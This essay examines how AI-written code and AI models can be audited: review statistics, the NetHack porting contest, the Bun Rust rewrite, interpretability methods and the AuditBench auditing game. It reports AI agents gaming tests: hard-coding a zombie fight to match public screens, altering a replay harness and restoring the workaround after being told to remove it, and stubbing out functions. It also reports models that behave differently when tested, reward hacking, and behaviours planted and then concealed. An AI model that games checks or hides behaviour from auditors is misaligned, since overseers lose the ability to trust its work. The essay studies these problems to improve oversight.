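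Anthropic has since published a ledger of its findings. In a review after five months, the security company VulnCheck noted that Anthropic claimed 421 fixes in the ledger, more than four times as many as in May. But one part of the ledger listed 82 vulnerabilities with identifiers from the public CVE catalogue, and another listed 70. Fixes that maintainers sometimes make without an announcement, which may have no public identifier, would not explain the difference, because both lists include only vulnerabilities that have one. VulnCheck suspected that an AI had written part of the ledger and that nobody had reviewed it closely enough.

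## What can replace reading when AI writes more code than people can review?

Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he moved Bun, a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the new version in Rust, with up to 64 of them working at once and Sumner as the only supervising engineer. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner works there.)

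The change added 1,009,272 lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 5,000 hours to read them once. At their fastest, the models wrote about 1,300 lines in a minute, which would take that person six and a half hours to read.

### How much human review is left

Bun is an extreme case, but Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer there now merges eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier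 incidents on claude.ai.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. The company met the goal in ten months. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

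| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled and the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%, so roughly nine times as many had no human reviewer. People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but most of their additional reviews were approvals without comment.

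The merge rate stayed roughly stable, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is fairly weak evidence even for that. The merge rate could stay stable while quality fell if reviewers became more lenient. Developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, and the share of pull requests that do so can fall because there are more pull requests of other kinds.

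Human review has not declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few very prolific contributors probably cause it. Among "fleet operators" (apparently people who run many agents at once), the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that were active throughout.

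### Two ports of the same game

The usual substitute for reading code is testing it. In *The Teleport Contest*, the computer scientist David Bau (2026) invited anyone to port NetHack, a dungeon game with 442,901 lines of C and Lua, to JavaScript. A port is a version of a program in another language or for another system. It should behave like the original, which in this contest means drawing exactly the same screen after every keystroke.

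The judge uses 88 recorded games and keeps half of them secret. Each recording fixes the player's keystrokes and the game's random seed. A port earns one point for each screen it matches, out of about 22,000. In December 2026 the leading contestants will have to adapt their ports to a slightly newer version of NetHack, and the more code they change, the more points they will lose.

In *Hunting Zombies*, Bau (2026) compares two entries written by AI agents. On 14 July, the entry Xeophon led the agents' category, with a nearly perfect score on the public games and a much lower one on the secret games. Owen Lockwood's entry, lockwo, was fourth. It had far fewer points overall, but the gap between its public and secret scores was much smaller.

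Both draw the right screens in a public game where a knight's pony bites a zombie and destroys it. The numbers behind the screens are different:

| After the fight | Original | Lockwo | Xeophon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony's hit points | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 7 |
| Zombie's hit points when removed | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Lockwo's code calculates the damage, subtracts it from the zombie's hit points and removes the zombie because it has none left. It then raises the pony's maximum hit points as a reward for the kill. Xeophon's code checks whether the attacker is a saddled pony, prints the expected messages and deletes the zombie without computing the fight. It rolls dice at two points and ignores the results, but the rolls are necessary because the game takes its random numbers from a fixed sequence, and a port that skipped one would get different results from then on.

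Any competent reviewer who read this passage would reject it immediately. But Xeophon's agent had written about 130,000 surviving lines in five weeks, which would take one person 650 hours to read. On an active day it added about 3,500 lines, which would take more than 17 hours to read. Bau found the passage by picking one game and following the code that drew two of its screens. This was a targeted search, prompted by the difference between the public and secret scores, though no test had failed in the game he picked.

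Secret tests therefore take little effort and can detect that a program has been fitted to the public ones. But they don't show which of the 130,000 lines are responsible, and they can miss errors that never reach the screen. In one secret game, Xeophon put a monster three squares from its correct position. The monster stayed in the dark for 60 keystrokes, so the screens didn't show the error.

### Recording the hidden state

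Lockwood gave his agent more to compare than the screens. His tool, which he calls an oracle, works like this:

1. He changed the original C program to record hidden facts after every keystroke, such as each monster's position, hit points, tameness and fear.
2. He had the JavaScript port record the same facts at the same moments.
3. A third program compares the two records and stops at the first difference. It reports the keystroke, the monster or object, the fact that differs, both values and the nearby place in the C code.

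Stopping at the first difference matters because one error can cause hundreds of others. If a monster is on the wrong square, it may attack the wrong target, which may change every later event. The first difference is much closer to the cause than the later ones. With this tool, Xeophon's port would have failed as soon as the zombie disappeared, and the report would have pointed the agent to the C code for combat.

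Bau attributes lockwo's smaller gap to the oracle. That is plausible, but he compares only two entries, which also differed in other ways. Lockwood organised the work around individual C functions, gave the agent the source of each one and rejected changes that made existing results worse. Lockwo's lower total also shows that a faithful port of part of a game can score less than a superficial port of more of it.

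### What the comparison depends on

The method needs a reference that the auditor trusts. A port is easier to check this way than a new release like the one that introduced Heartbleed, because none of its behaviour is supposed to change. Any difference is therefore a fault in the port or in the recording. The two programs also have to receive the same inputs and random numbers, or they will differ for harmless reasons.

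If the reference is wrong, a faithful port will be wrong in the same way. The contest rules explicitly require contestants to reproduce NetHack's bugs. An auditor who wants to know whether the reference itself is any good needs a different method.

Somebody also has to choose what to record. Lockwood's tool can't detect an error in a fact he left out, or in a part of the game that none of his recordings reaches. Someone who plants a fault can exploit both gaps.

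The comparison program needs protection from the agents whose work it checks. Before the contest, Bau spent four months trying to port NetHack with his own agents, comparing screens and random-number calls with the original. For three weeks, about 18 recorded games kept failing because the port didn't wait properly for the player's input. The agents treated the failures as measurement errors and changed the replay system to hold back some events until they lined up with the recording. They invented a term, "sparse boundary frames", for the steps that supposedly needed this treatment.

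When Bau told the agents to remove the workaround, many tests that had passed only because of it began to fail, so the agents put it back. Later, with three games still failing, the agents spent their time recording new games that the port could already handle, which improved the statistics. Bau eventually discarded more than 200,000 lines and started again. In the contest, the judge overwrites the scoring files before every run so that contestants' changes to them have no effect.

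### The argument over Bun

Sumner merged the Bun port after it had passed the project's entire test suite on six platforms. The suite makes more than a million checks on some of them. It is written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so it didn't have to be rewritten to test the new version. Sumner didn't skip or delete any tests, and he made sure they were really running.

He also had models review each other's work. One wrote the code, and he gave at least two others the changes, but not the first model's reasoning, and had them look for ways the code could be wrong. One reviewer found that the program would free some memory while a library was still using it, and then free it again. When a mistake kept recurring, such as some models replacing functions that caused errors with empty ones to get the code to compile, Sumner changed the models' instructions instead of correcting each case by hand.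 He read a lot of the code himself, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side, but doesn't claim to have read it all.

Andrew Kelley (2026) replied the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. He leads the Zig project and had fallen out with Bun over the quality of its code. He asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be trusted with a million lines of "unreviewed slop". He thinks projects get rid of bugs mainly by having engineers spend time finding them.

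"Unreviewed" is accurate only if it means unreviewed by people. Sumner says two models reviewed every line before it was added, so this was an exhaustive review by machine. But the reviewers were Claude models, like the models that wrote the code, and may have had the same blind spots.

Kelley's question is a good answer to anyone who thinks the tests catch everything, but Sumner says that a change of this size was bound to introduce some faults. A test suite can also be good at showing that two versions behave alike even if it misses bugs they share. Kelley's objection is stronger for new bugs of the kinds the suite had been missing. In Bun, many of these were memory errors, and Sumner is relying on Rust's compiler to reject them. The compiler can't do so reliably in the roughly 4% of the code in blocks marked "unsafe".

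Nineteen known faults got past both the tests and the reviewers, and Bun's developers have since fixed them. Two of them show different weaknesses:

- A line that added a file to a list was inside an assertion, a check that programmers use during development. Zig runs the contents of such a check in every build, but Rust removes this kind of check from the version that users receive. The development version therefore worked, while the released one sometimes failed to update a web page after a file changed.
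- A model used a placeholder of 64 for the size of a storage block, which lowered the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded this limit. It also exposed an old error that the models had faithfully copied from the Zig code.

Lockwood's method would probably have caught the missing file if someone had recorded that list in the released builds of both versions. It would have missed the filename limit unless one of the recordings used a very large project. Someone reading the code might have caught it, because a comment next to the 64 described it as a stand-in.

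Nineteen faults is a small number for a million lines, but the count includes only those that somebody noticed in the eight weeks after the merge. The port did get heavy use in that time. Claude Code had been running on it since 17 June, and Willison (2026) confirmed in July that his copy contained the new version. Sumner also reports 11 rounds of AI security review and 100 billion fuzzing runs on Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret files. The fuzzing led to about 15 fixes.

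Unlike the contest, the port had no secret tests. The models worked through the failing tests one by one until none were left, but Xeophon's nearly perfect public score shows how little passing visible tests can prove. Bun's models had less room to pass the tests without writing correct code, since they translated each file from the original and the reviewers checked the translation against it. Still, if Sumner had kept a few hundred of the 4,174 test files away from the models until the end, he could have compared their results on tests they had and hadn't seen.

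### Code without an original

Much of the code that AI writes has no earlier version to compare it with. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests for new features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall. An auditor can still record a new program's hidden state, but has to check it against rules instead of another program's record. In NetHack, one rule might be that a monster killed in a fight has no hit points left. This would have exposed Xeophon's zombie without the C original. Detecting that the pony's maximum should have risen to 8 would have required a separate rule.

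Reading can help auditors decide which rules to write. Bau learned by reading a few dozen lines of pony code that hit points were worth recording, and a program can then check hit points after every keystroke in every game. He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and that they track which code people no longer read. An auditor could use that record to choose what to read next.

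## Can the weights of a neural network be read from end to end?

Anyone who opened the right file in Xeophon's port could see that its code never computed the fight with the zombie. A neural network has no such passage, because training produces only weights, which are numbers such as 0.37 or −1.2. A large language model can have a trillion of them. Reading one weight a second without a break would take about 31,700 years, and the reader would still understand very little about the model.

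### One weight at a time

A neuron, one of the network's small calculating units, multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. In simple designs, it then replaces a negative total with zero and passes the result on. A weight of 0.37 only determines how strongly one neuron's output affects another's total. To understand the weight's effect on the network, a reader must know what both neurons respond to, which depends on earlier weights, and what later neurons do with the result, which depends on later weights. A line of code also depends on its surroundings, but a programmer can usually make some sense of it on its own.

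Even the size of a weight can be arbitrary. In these simple networks, doubling all the weights leading into a neuron and halving all the weights leading out of it doesn't change the output. *AlgZoo*, a study of very small networks by the Alignment Research Center, uses this freedom to rescale some weights to exactly 1 or −1 before the analysis.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights have a recognisable purpose anyway. Their procedure has four steps:

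1. They set one weight to zero and record where in a body of text the model's predictions change most.
2. A language model reads those places and writes about 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, for example that the current word is one of a certain list of numbers.
3. A program restores the weight only where a rule applies, then only where it doesn't. A good rule recovers at least 75% of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25% in the second. It may apply to no more than half the text, because a rule that always applied would pass automatically.
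4. They test the best rule again on ten new pieces of text.

In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, 12% of the sampled weights had a rule that worked on the text the rule was derived from, but only 0.4% had one that worked reliably on new text. Even those rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Why one neuron has several meanings

A network has far fewer neurons than weights, so there are fewer units to read, but a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An auditor who saw it respond to Korean and labelled it "Korean text" would miss the other kinds of text.

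The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Suppose two neurons represent five features. Their outputs define a point on a flat surface, where each feature can have its own direction, 72 degrees from the next. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's direction.

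If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 (the cosine of 72°), and the other two features read −0.81 (the cosine of 144°). The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and replace negative results with zero, which leaves only feature 1. This fails if features 1 and 3 are present together. Each then reads 0.19, and feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.62, so the same procedure leaves only feature 2, which is absent. Superposition therefore works well only if features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

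Anthropic's researchers tried to avoid the problem by training networks with very few neurons active at a time. This removed superposition, but many neurons still had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain why with the example of a network that has only one neuron, which is either on or off. The network must predict which of four equally likely words comes next, and each word is signalled by a different feature. If the neuron responds to one feature, the network predicts that feature's word perfectly but has to guess among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two features, the network can always narrow the choice to two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training minimises the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

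### Splitting activations into features

The alternative is to leave the network as it is and separate its features afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If **x** is a list of activations, the autoencoder approximates it as

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where *b* is a fixed starting point, each *dᵢ* is the direction of one feature and *fᵢ* is how active that feature is. If every direction has a length of 1, training minimises

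|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ determines how much the penalty counts.

As a small example, let *b* be zero, λ be 1 and the activations be (3, 4). The dictionary contains three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

| Features used | Error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First at 3, second at 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
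| Third at 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Third at 4.5 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The penalty pushes the autoencoder to use one feature instead of two. It also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the feature's activation, even though the dictionary contains exactly the right direction, because a slightly lower activation reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error.

Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion sets of activations. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

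### Listing every feature

An auditor with a complete dictionary of a model's features could read the features instead of the weights. In 2022, Anthropic researchers and their collaborators proposed using such a dictionary to gain confidence that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Reviewing every feature would be an exhaustive review, and it might reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

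They expected the auditor to try to show that no feature representing deception takes part in certain computations, such as those that determine the model's answers to users. Some such feature would have to exist, because a model that understands the world needs to represent deception, if only to follow the plot of a novel. To rule out its involvement, the auditor would need a complete list of features, a correct description of each one, and knowledge of how they combine.

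In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the network. Many features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
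| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary was still incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how common it was. A dictionary with *n* live features had about a 50% chance of including a concept that made up slightly less than 1/*n* of the training text. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features, more than 80 times as many as the largest one had.

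This is a serious weakness for an auditor worried about backdoors, because a backdoor's trigger can be extremely rare. Even if the dictionary included a feature for the trigger, that feature might look dead. A feature that activates once in a billion tokens has about a 1% chance of activating in a sample of 10 million.

A missing feature doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept either. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A larger dictionary can also just divide concepts more finely. The smallest dictionary had a single San Francisco feature, which became two in the next dictionary and eleven in the largest.

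The autoencoders also left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. That figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour they miss, because a small change in activations can matter more than a large one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how networks work internally, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team writes that the reconstruction error is significant and "shows no signs of going away". Some new designs reduced the error, but the team couldn't tell what the remaining error meant for the usefulness of the features.

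### Machine-written descriptions

The features in a dictionary come without names. At one minute each, naming the 12 million live features would take a person 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore have language models write most of the descriptions, based on texts in which each feature is active.

Templeton and colleagues tested 100 random features and 100 random neurons in this way. Claude 3 Opus described each one, then used the description to predict how active it would be on other text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. For four features with simple meanings, the researchers also had Opus rate how well about 1,000 examples per feature matched the description. The match was close when a feature was strongly active but less reliable when it was weakly active. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, also responded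 weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

These ratings measure something like precision, the share of a feature's activity that fits the description. The researchers had more trouble measuring recall, how reliably the feature responds when the concept is present. An auditor who wants to rule something out needs recall most, because a feature labelled "deception" that responds to only half of all deception would give false reassurance.

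A description can also be too narrow. One feature responded to a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in a short program. It did not respond to spelling mistakes in English prose, so "typos in code" looked like a reasonable label. But the feature also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. Templeton and colleagues needed a series of experiments to conclude that this one feature represented a broad range of errors in code, and they suspected that other features covered errors it missed.

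Most of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules for Pythia-70m that fitted the original text failed on new text. Features are probably easier to describe than weights, so descriptions of features should fail less often on new text. But any description still needs testing on examples other than the ones it came from.

Machine-written descriptions are affordable for dictionaries of this size. If testing a description means rating 1,000 examples of 100 tokens each, at $1 per million tokens, it costs 10 cents per feature, which is $1.2 million for 12 million features and $100 million for a billion. Accuracy is the bigger difficulty. If 99% of the descriptions were right, 120,000 of the 12 million would still be wrong, and the auditor wouldn't know which ones.

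### How features combine

Fewer than 300 features in these dictionaries were active on an average token. That is manageable for a single token, but 300 features form about 45,000 pairs, and the 12 million live features could form about 72 trillion. A dangerous behaviour might depend on a combination of features that are harmless alone. Templeton and colleagues also warn that a model can have features related to lying because it represents the concept, even if it never lies.

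Superposition also makes it hard to read from the weights which features affect each other. In the example with two neurons, feature 1 produced a reading of 0.31 for feature 2 even though the two were unrelated. The weights contain many accidental connections of this kind. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call them interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider them a central obstacle to understanding a whole model instead of a single example.

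Researchers can largely avoid the obstacle by tracing one answer at a time. They choose a prompt, find the features active on it and calculate how much each contributes to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph. It omits most accidental connections because at least one of the features they link is inactive. Olah and colleagues say this was their main reason for studying such graphs.

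Attribution graphs are a form of targeted search, because the prompt determines which features the researcher sees. They can explain an answer that already looks suspicious. But if a particular phrase triggers a backdoor, a graph for a prompt without that phrase will probably not reveal the backdoor.

### Knowledge that is not on any list

So far the difficulty has been finding and describing all the features. An interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind has argued in a personal essay that a complete list of simple concepts may not exist. He accepts that networks represent many recognisable things as directions in their activations, but doubts that they represent everything they have learned this way.

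Part of his argument is about what counts as one concept. "Dog" could be a single feature or a collection of breeds. If a network stores three colours and three shapes separately, it has six features, but an autoencoder with a large enough dictionary might list nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". This longer list would hide how the network works.

Some features may also have no meaning outside the computation that uses them. A program that repeats an operation needs to count the repetitions, but the count doesn't correspond to anything in its input or output. If a feature in a network kept such a count, describing the feature by the texts that activate it might be useless.

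His most important objection is that a system can behave as if it had a goal or knew something without representing that goal or knowledge anywhere. A chess program may prefer one move because a search through millions of positions favoured it, though no single part of the program contains the reason. Bacteria likewise behave in ways that help them reproduce, but they don't represent that goal internally. If a model's deception came from many small habits, a search for a "deception" feature could fail even with a perfect dictionary.

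He would be surprised to find a literal search like the chess program's inside a language model, and he doesn't claim that any particular danger is missing from the dictionaries. His objection mainly affects what an auditor can conclude. Finding a suspicious feature is still informative, but if some behaviours never have a feature of their own, failing to find one is much weaker evidence of safety.

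### Splitting up the weights

Dictionaries of activations show what a network represents but not how its weights compute it, so some researchers have begun to take the weights apart directly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced one method. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a later version to a whole language model with 67 million weights in four layers. Several of them work at the interpretability company Goodfire.

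Their method writes each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output. This invented layer has two inputs, two outputs and four weights:

| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 2 = 2 + 0 | 2 = 2 + 0 |
| To output 2 | 4 = 1 + 3 | −2 = 1 − 3 |

The first number in each sum belongs to a piece that responds to the total of the two inputs, and the second to a piece that responds to the difference between them. If both inputs are 1, the second piece contributes nothing, so removing it leaves the outputs at 4 and 2. The weight of 4 belongs partly to each piece, so someone who read it as a single number could not tell what it was for.

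Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces to meet four conditions:

- Together with an explicit remainder, they add up to the original weights.
- As few pieces as possible are necessary for any one input.
- Removing any combination of the unnecessary pieces barely changes the output.
- Each piece is simple.

The third condition is the hardest to check. Thirty unnecessary pieces can be combined in about a billion ways, and if only a few of those combinations do damage, random sampling will probably miss them. The earlier version of the method sampled combinations at random, but the new version searches for the most damaging one it can find and trains the pieces to withstand it.

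The pieces were about as easy to interpret as features from activation-based methods, and the method was less prone than those methods to splitting one concept into many. In one case, two pieces together detected "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". The researchers also used what they had learned to rewrite part of the model's handling of emotions by hand, and the effects were predictable.

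The first condition could be especially useful to an auditor, because whatever the pieces leave out stays in the remainder, where the auditor can measure its size and effect. But someone still has to interpret the pieces, and a model with a trillion weights is about 15,000 times as large as this one.

### Models trained to be readable

Another approach is to build a model that is easier to read. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. They looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connected parts that can perform a given task. On their simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar overall prediction error. When they disabled a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed, which confirms that the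 model used the circuit.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied their test for single weights to one of these models, which writes Python code and has about 99% of its weights at zero. They also tested two models trained on simple stories, one sparse and one dense. The percentages cover only weights that are not zero:

| Model | Rule works on the original text | On one new text | Reliably on new text |
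|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Story model (dense) | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Story model (sparse) | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Python model (sparse) | 37% | 35% | 15% |

The story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. Sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable rule, but at least 85% of the remaining weights in each sparse model had no such rule. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had one.

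Sparse models also take a lot of compute to train for what they can do. Google DeepMind's team sees no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for the most capable models. Gao and colleagues suggest connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one through "bridges", which translate the activations of one into those of the other. Researchers might then study the sparse model to learn about the dense one. An auditor who did this would also have to show that the two models worked in the same way, including on unusual inputs, because a backdoor in the dense model might have no counterpart in the sparse one.

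### Thirty-two weights

None of these methods has produced a complete explanation of a language model. ARC has tried to explain much smaller networks. Each network in its main series receives a list of numbers and must output the position of the second largest.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
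| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

ARC sets a demanding standard for explanations, which must predict a network's accuracy from its weights without running it on examples. ARC also counts, in bits, the facts about the weights that the explanation takes as given. For the smallest network, the total is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons between calculated values, and about 22 for two pairs of values that happen to be almost equal. This total should not exceed the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. ARC thinks this is plausible here, in which case the explanation leaves no coincidence unaccounted for.

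The researchers explained the smallest network by working through every case. This becomes impossible in deeper networks because the number of cases grows exponentially. In the network with 432 weights, they worked out what five of the 16 neurons do. One of them stores approximately the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate this way. Readers who took up the challenge have since described more of the network's behaviour, but such a description does not meet ARC's standard until it yields an estimate of the network's accuracy.

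Other groups have studied larger networks that match brackets or do modular arithmetic, and some of these networks count as understood by a looser standard. A person can understand many circuits in sparse models within a day, but each circuit covers one simple task, and the rest of the model remains unexplained.

### Whether to aim for complete understanding

Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (1 December 2025) why the team had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons besides the error of sparse autoencoders. Features can be spread over several layers. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Modern models also reason at length and use outside tools,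 so much of what needs explaining no longer happens in a single pass through the network.

The team prefers to start with a practical problem and try the simplest method first. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose usual tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, and the model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They derived that direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

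DeepMind's team still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, including a goal that other researchers had planted in a model. The autoencoders were disappointing when the target was already known. For instance, the team had expected detectors built from a few readable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models at OpenAI, argues for pursuing full understanding, speaking for himself and not his team. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also expects future models to differ greatly from current ones, and researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict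 when it will fail.

The two sides agree on much of the evidence. Gao writes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, and that complete understanding may be impossible. DeepMind's team doesn't call the ambitious work useless or want it to stop. The two sides disagree mainly about how to measure progress and how long to wait for it. Gao wants to develop stricter tests of explanations and work towards a fully readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. DeepMind's team wants results within about ten years, preferably sooner, and thinks ambitious research should also be judged by how well it does on practical tasks.

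The practical approach has the better record so far for finding a particular problem. It is much less suited to showing that a model has no problems, because each of its methods needs a target. But a commenter on Gao's post points out that even a narrow question can require understanding the whole model, because an auditor who wants to be certain of the answer has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere would change it. The seL4 team faced the same difficulty with data shared between parts of the kernel. The team succeeded for 7,500 lines of purpose-built code, whereas ARC's largest success is a network with 32 weights.

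## How are hidden behaviours searched for inside a model?

Researchers measure the recall of a search for hidden behaviours with auditing games, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and ask other people to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in its scoring, a habit known as reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the goal. It also mentions a game with models that deliberately did badly on tests, where sending messages and reading the replies was not enough to identify them.

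Four teams are too few to compare search methods, and people can't replay a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start each game with no memory of the last one.

### AuditBench

The group planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. Some, such as flattery, show up in many ordinary conversations. Others depend on the situation. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

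The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained one version of the model on 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of these models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using either a milder or a stronger method. These combinations produced 56 models.

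The auditor is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then names ten behaviours the target might have. The run counts as a success if any of the ten is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target model with each of 13 sets of tools.

The agent can always chat with the target. Three of the extra tools get around the target's training as an assistant, because a model that conceals something in its replies may still reveal it elsewhere:

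- Text completion gives the target a piece of plain text to continue, without the format of a chat.
- User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of a reply.
- Prefilling supplies the first words of the target's reply.

Each of these also has an assisted version, in which a helper model writes many different prompts and returns all the results at once.

| Tools in addition to chat | Success rate |
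|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The last tool adds to the target's activations a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers, and shows the agent the replies with and without the change. This hindered the agent because the altered model's replies often described faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated.

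Four other tools used the target's internals, including a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features. On the easiest group of models, those with planted documents and the milder concealment, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. The agent did best with tools that don't need access to the weights.

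These rates are generous in one respect, since a run can count as successful despite nine wrong guesses. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model without any.

### Useful evidence that the agent doesn't use

Several tools gave evidence of the behaviour but didn't help the agent identify it. One planted behaviour is to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the cheating.

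The agent never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Assisted text completion automates much of the agent's work, which probably explains most of the difference between 35% and 58%.

A tool can also distract agents from better methods. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with no extra tools. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage and similar dangers, and half of the agents that read its summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries found one behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents with no extra tools.

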